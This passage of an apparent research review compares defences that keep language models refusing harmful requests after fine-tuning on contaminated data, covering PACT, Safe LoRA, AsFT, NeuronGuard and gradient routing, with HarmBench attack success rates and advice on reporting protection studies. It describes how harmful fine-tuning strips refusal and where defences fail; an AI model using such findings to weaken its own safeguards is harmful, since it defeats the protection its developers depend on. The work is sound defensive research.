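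No published study seems to compare an output constraint directly with freezing the top-ranked weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, where they tested their output penalty, PACT, against two methods that restrict the direction of weight updates. PACT penalises changes in the probabilities of 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot". Safe LoRA projects updates onto directions that separate a safety-trained model from its base version, and AsFT penalises updates that stray from such directions. One tenth of the 5,000 training examples were harmful. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench.

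| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, news | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Gemma-2-9B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| No protection | 95.0% | 94.5% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 95.0% | 44.5% | 9.0% | 57.0% |
| AsFT | 70.5% | 48.0% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| PACT | 13.5% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 14.5% |

The weight-based methods worked well in some settings and failed in others. Safe LoRA kept Llama-3.1-8B safe, but the model's maths accuracy ended slightly lower than before fine-tuning. PACT was the safest of the three methods in every column of the results, and the models still learned from fine-tuning.

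An output penalty does not always work well. On the news task, an ordinary KL penalty over all tokens left the attack success rate at 73%, and restricting the penalty to the refusal tokens lowered the rate only to 69%. Weighting the most typical tokens more heavily brought it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from computing part of the original model's predictions without the user's request. This helps because a harmful example makes even the original model less likely to refuse. PACT also needs a ranking, since it selects the tokens that safety training made more likely, but its results stayed fairly stable when the list grew from 50 tokens to 1,600.

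These results mainly concern contaminated training data. When the data contained no harmful examples, unprotected fine-tuning on news raised the attack success rate only from 7% to 8%. Replaying stored examples can also harm some abilities. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reports that heavy replay of old data helped with ordinary language tasks but severely damaged code generation.

Training can also make refusal depend on more of the network. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to refuse harmful prompts while its current safety neurons are switched off. The method regularly searches for safety neurons again and switches off any new ones it finds, so that refusal spreads to still others. In tests, attacks that disguised prompts or deleted neurons had success rates near zero. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that training for redundancy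 made refusal more robust to deletion. Neither result shows that refusal would survive later fine-tuning, which can change all the neurons at once.

### Choosing the weights before training

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that removes the need to search the model for a behaviour afterwards. The developer reserves some weights and blocks gradients during training so that chosen examples update only those weights.

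In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a successor of this method to confine knowledge of biology in a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for this knowledge, then set those weights to zero after training. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its biology knowledge, compared with 50 after a method that suppresses knowledge in an already trained model. Reaching the same performance on other topics took about 5% more computation.

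Gradient routing doesn't always require training from scratch. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to existing models of up to 32 billion parameters by adding new neurons.

A developer could protect refusal by training it into reserved weights and then freezing them. The developer would choose those weights, so the mask would be the same on every attempt. No one seems to have tested this, and success at removal may not carry over to protection. Biology knowledge was slow to return after removal because little of it remained outside the reserved weights. If refusal were confined in the same way, the model would have no other means of refusing when fine-tuning changed the inputs to those weights or stopped later layers from using their output.

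### What a protection study should report

Researchers who use a ranked mask to freeze parameters should report how much the mask changes between random samples from one prompt collection, and between collections. The most useful figure is the pairwise overlap between masks at the cut-off used for freezing, reported alongside the overlap expected by chance and the overlap with a mask computed from harmless text. If masks differ between samples from one collection, the developer needs more examples, and if they differ only between collections, the developer needs more varied ones.

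The study also needs a random control matched by layer, and Lee and colleagues recommend a matched control for repair methods too. They tested a repair similar to Safe LoRA against attackers who knew about it, and the repair worked no better than shrinking the whole update by the same amount.

Safety tests should include kinds of harm that are missing from the calibration set. With ten categories, a researcher could compute the mask from nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each category. Each category needs a fairly large test set, because 10 harmful answers to 100 requests are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 17%. The tests should also include harmless requests, since one repair that Lee and colleagues tried raised refusals of harmful requests to 98% but also made the model refuse 66% of harmless ones.

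Finally, the study should vary the amount of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments once with fixed settings, and that earlier studies disagree on whether more epochs make a model less safe. Results from a single setting can be very misleading. Lee and colleagues repaired Llama-3.1-8B by removing the two largest directions from each weight update, which restored refusals to 99% of their original rate in a model given three epochs of harmful training, but to only 35% in one given eight.

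One way to report the result is as the number of training steps before compliance passes a fixed level, such as 20%. If that takes 50 steps without freezing, 60 with the random control and 150 with the ranked mask, the ranking gives the developer 90 more steps of training than the random control does.
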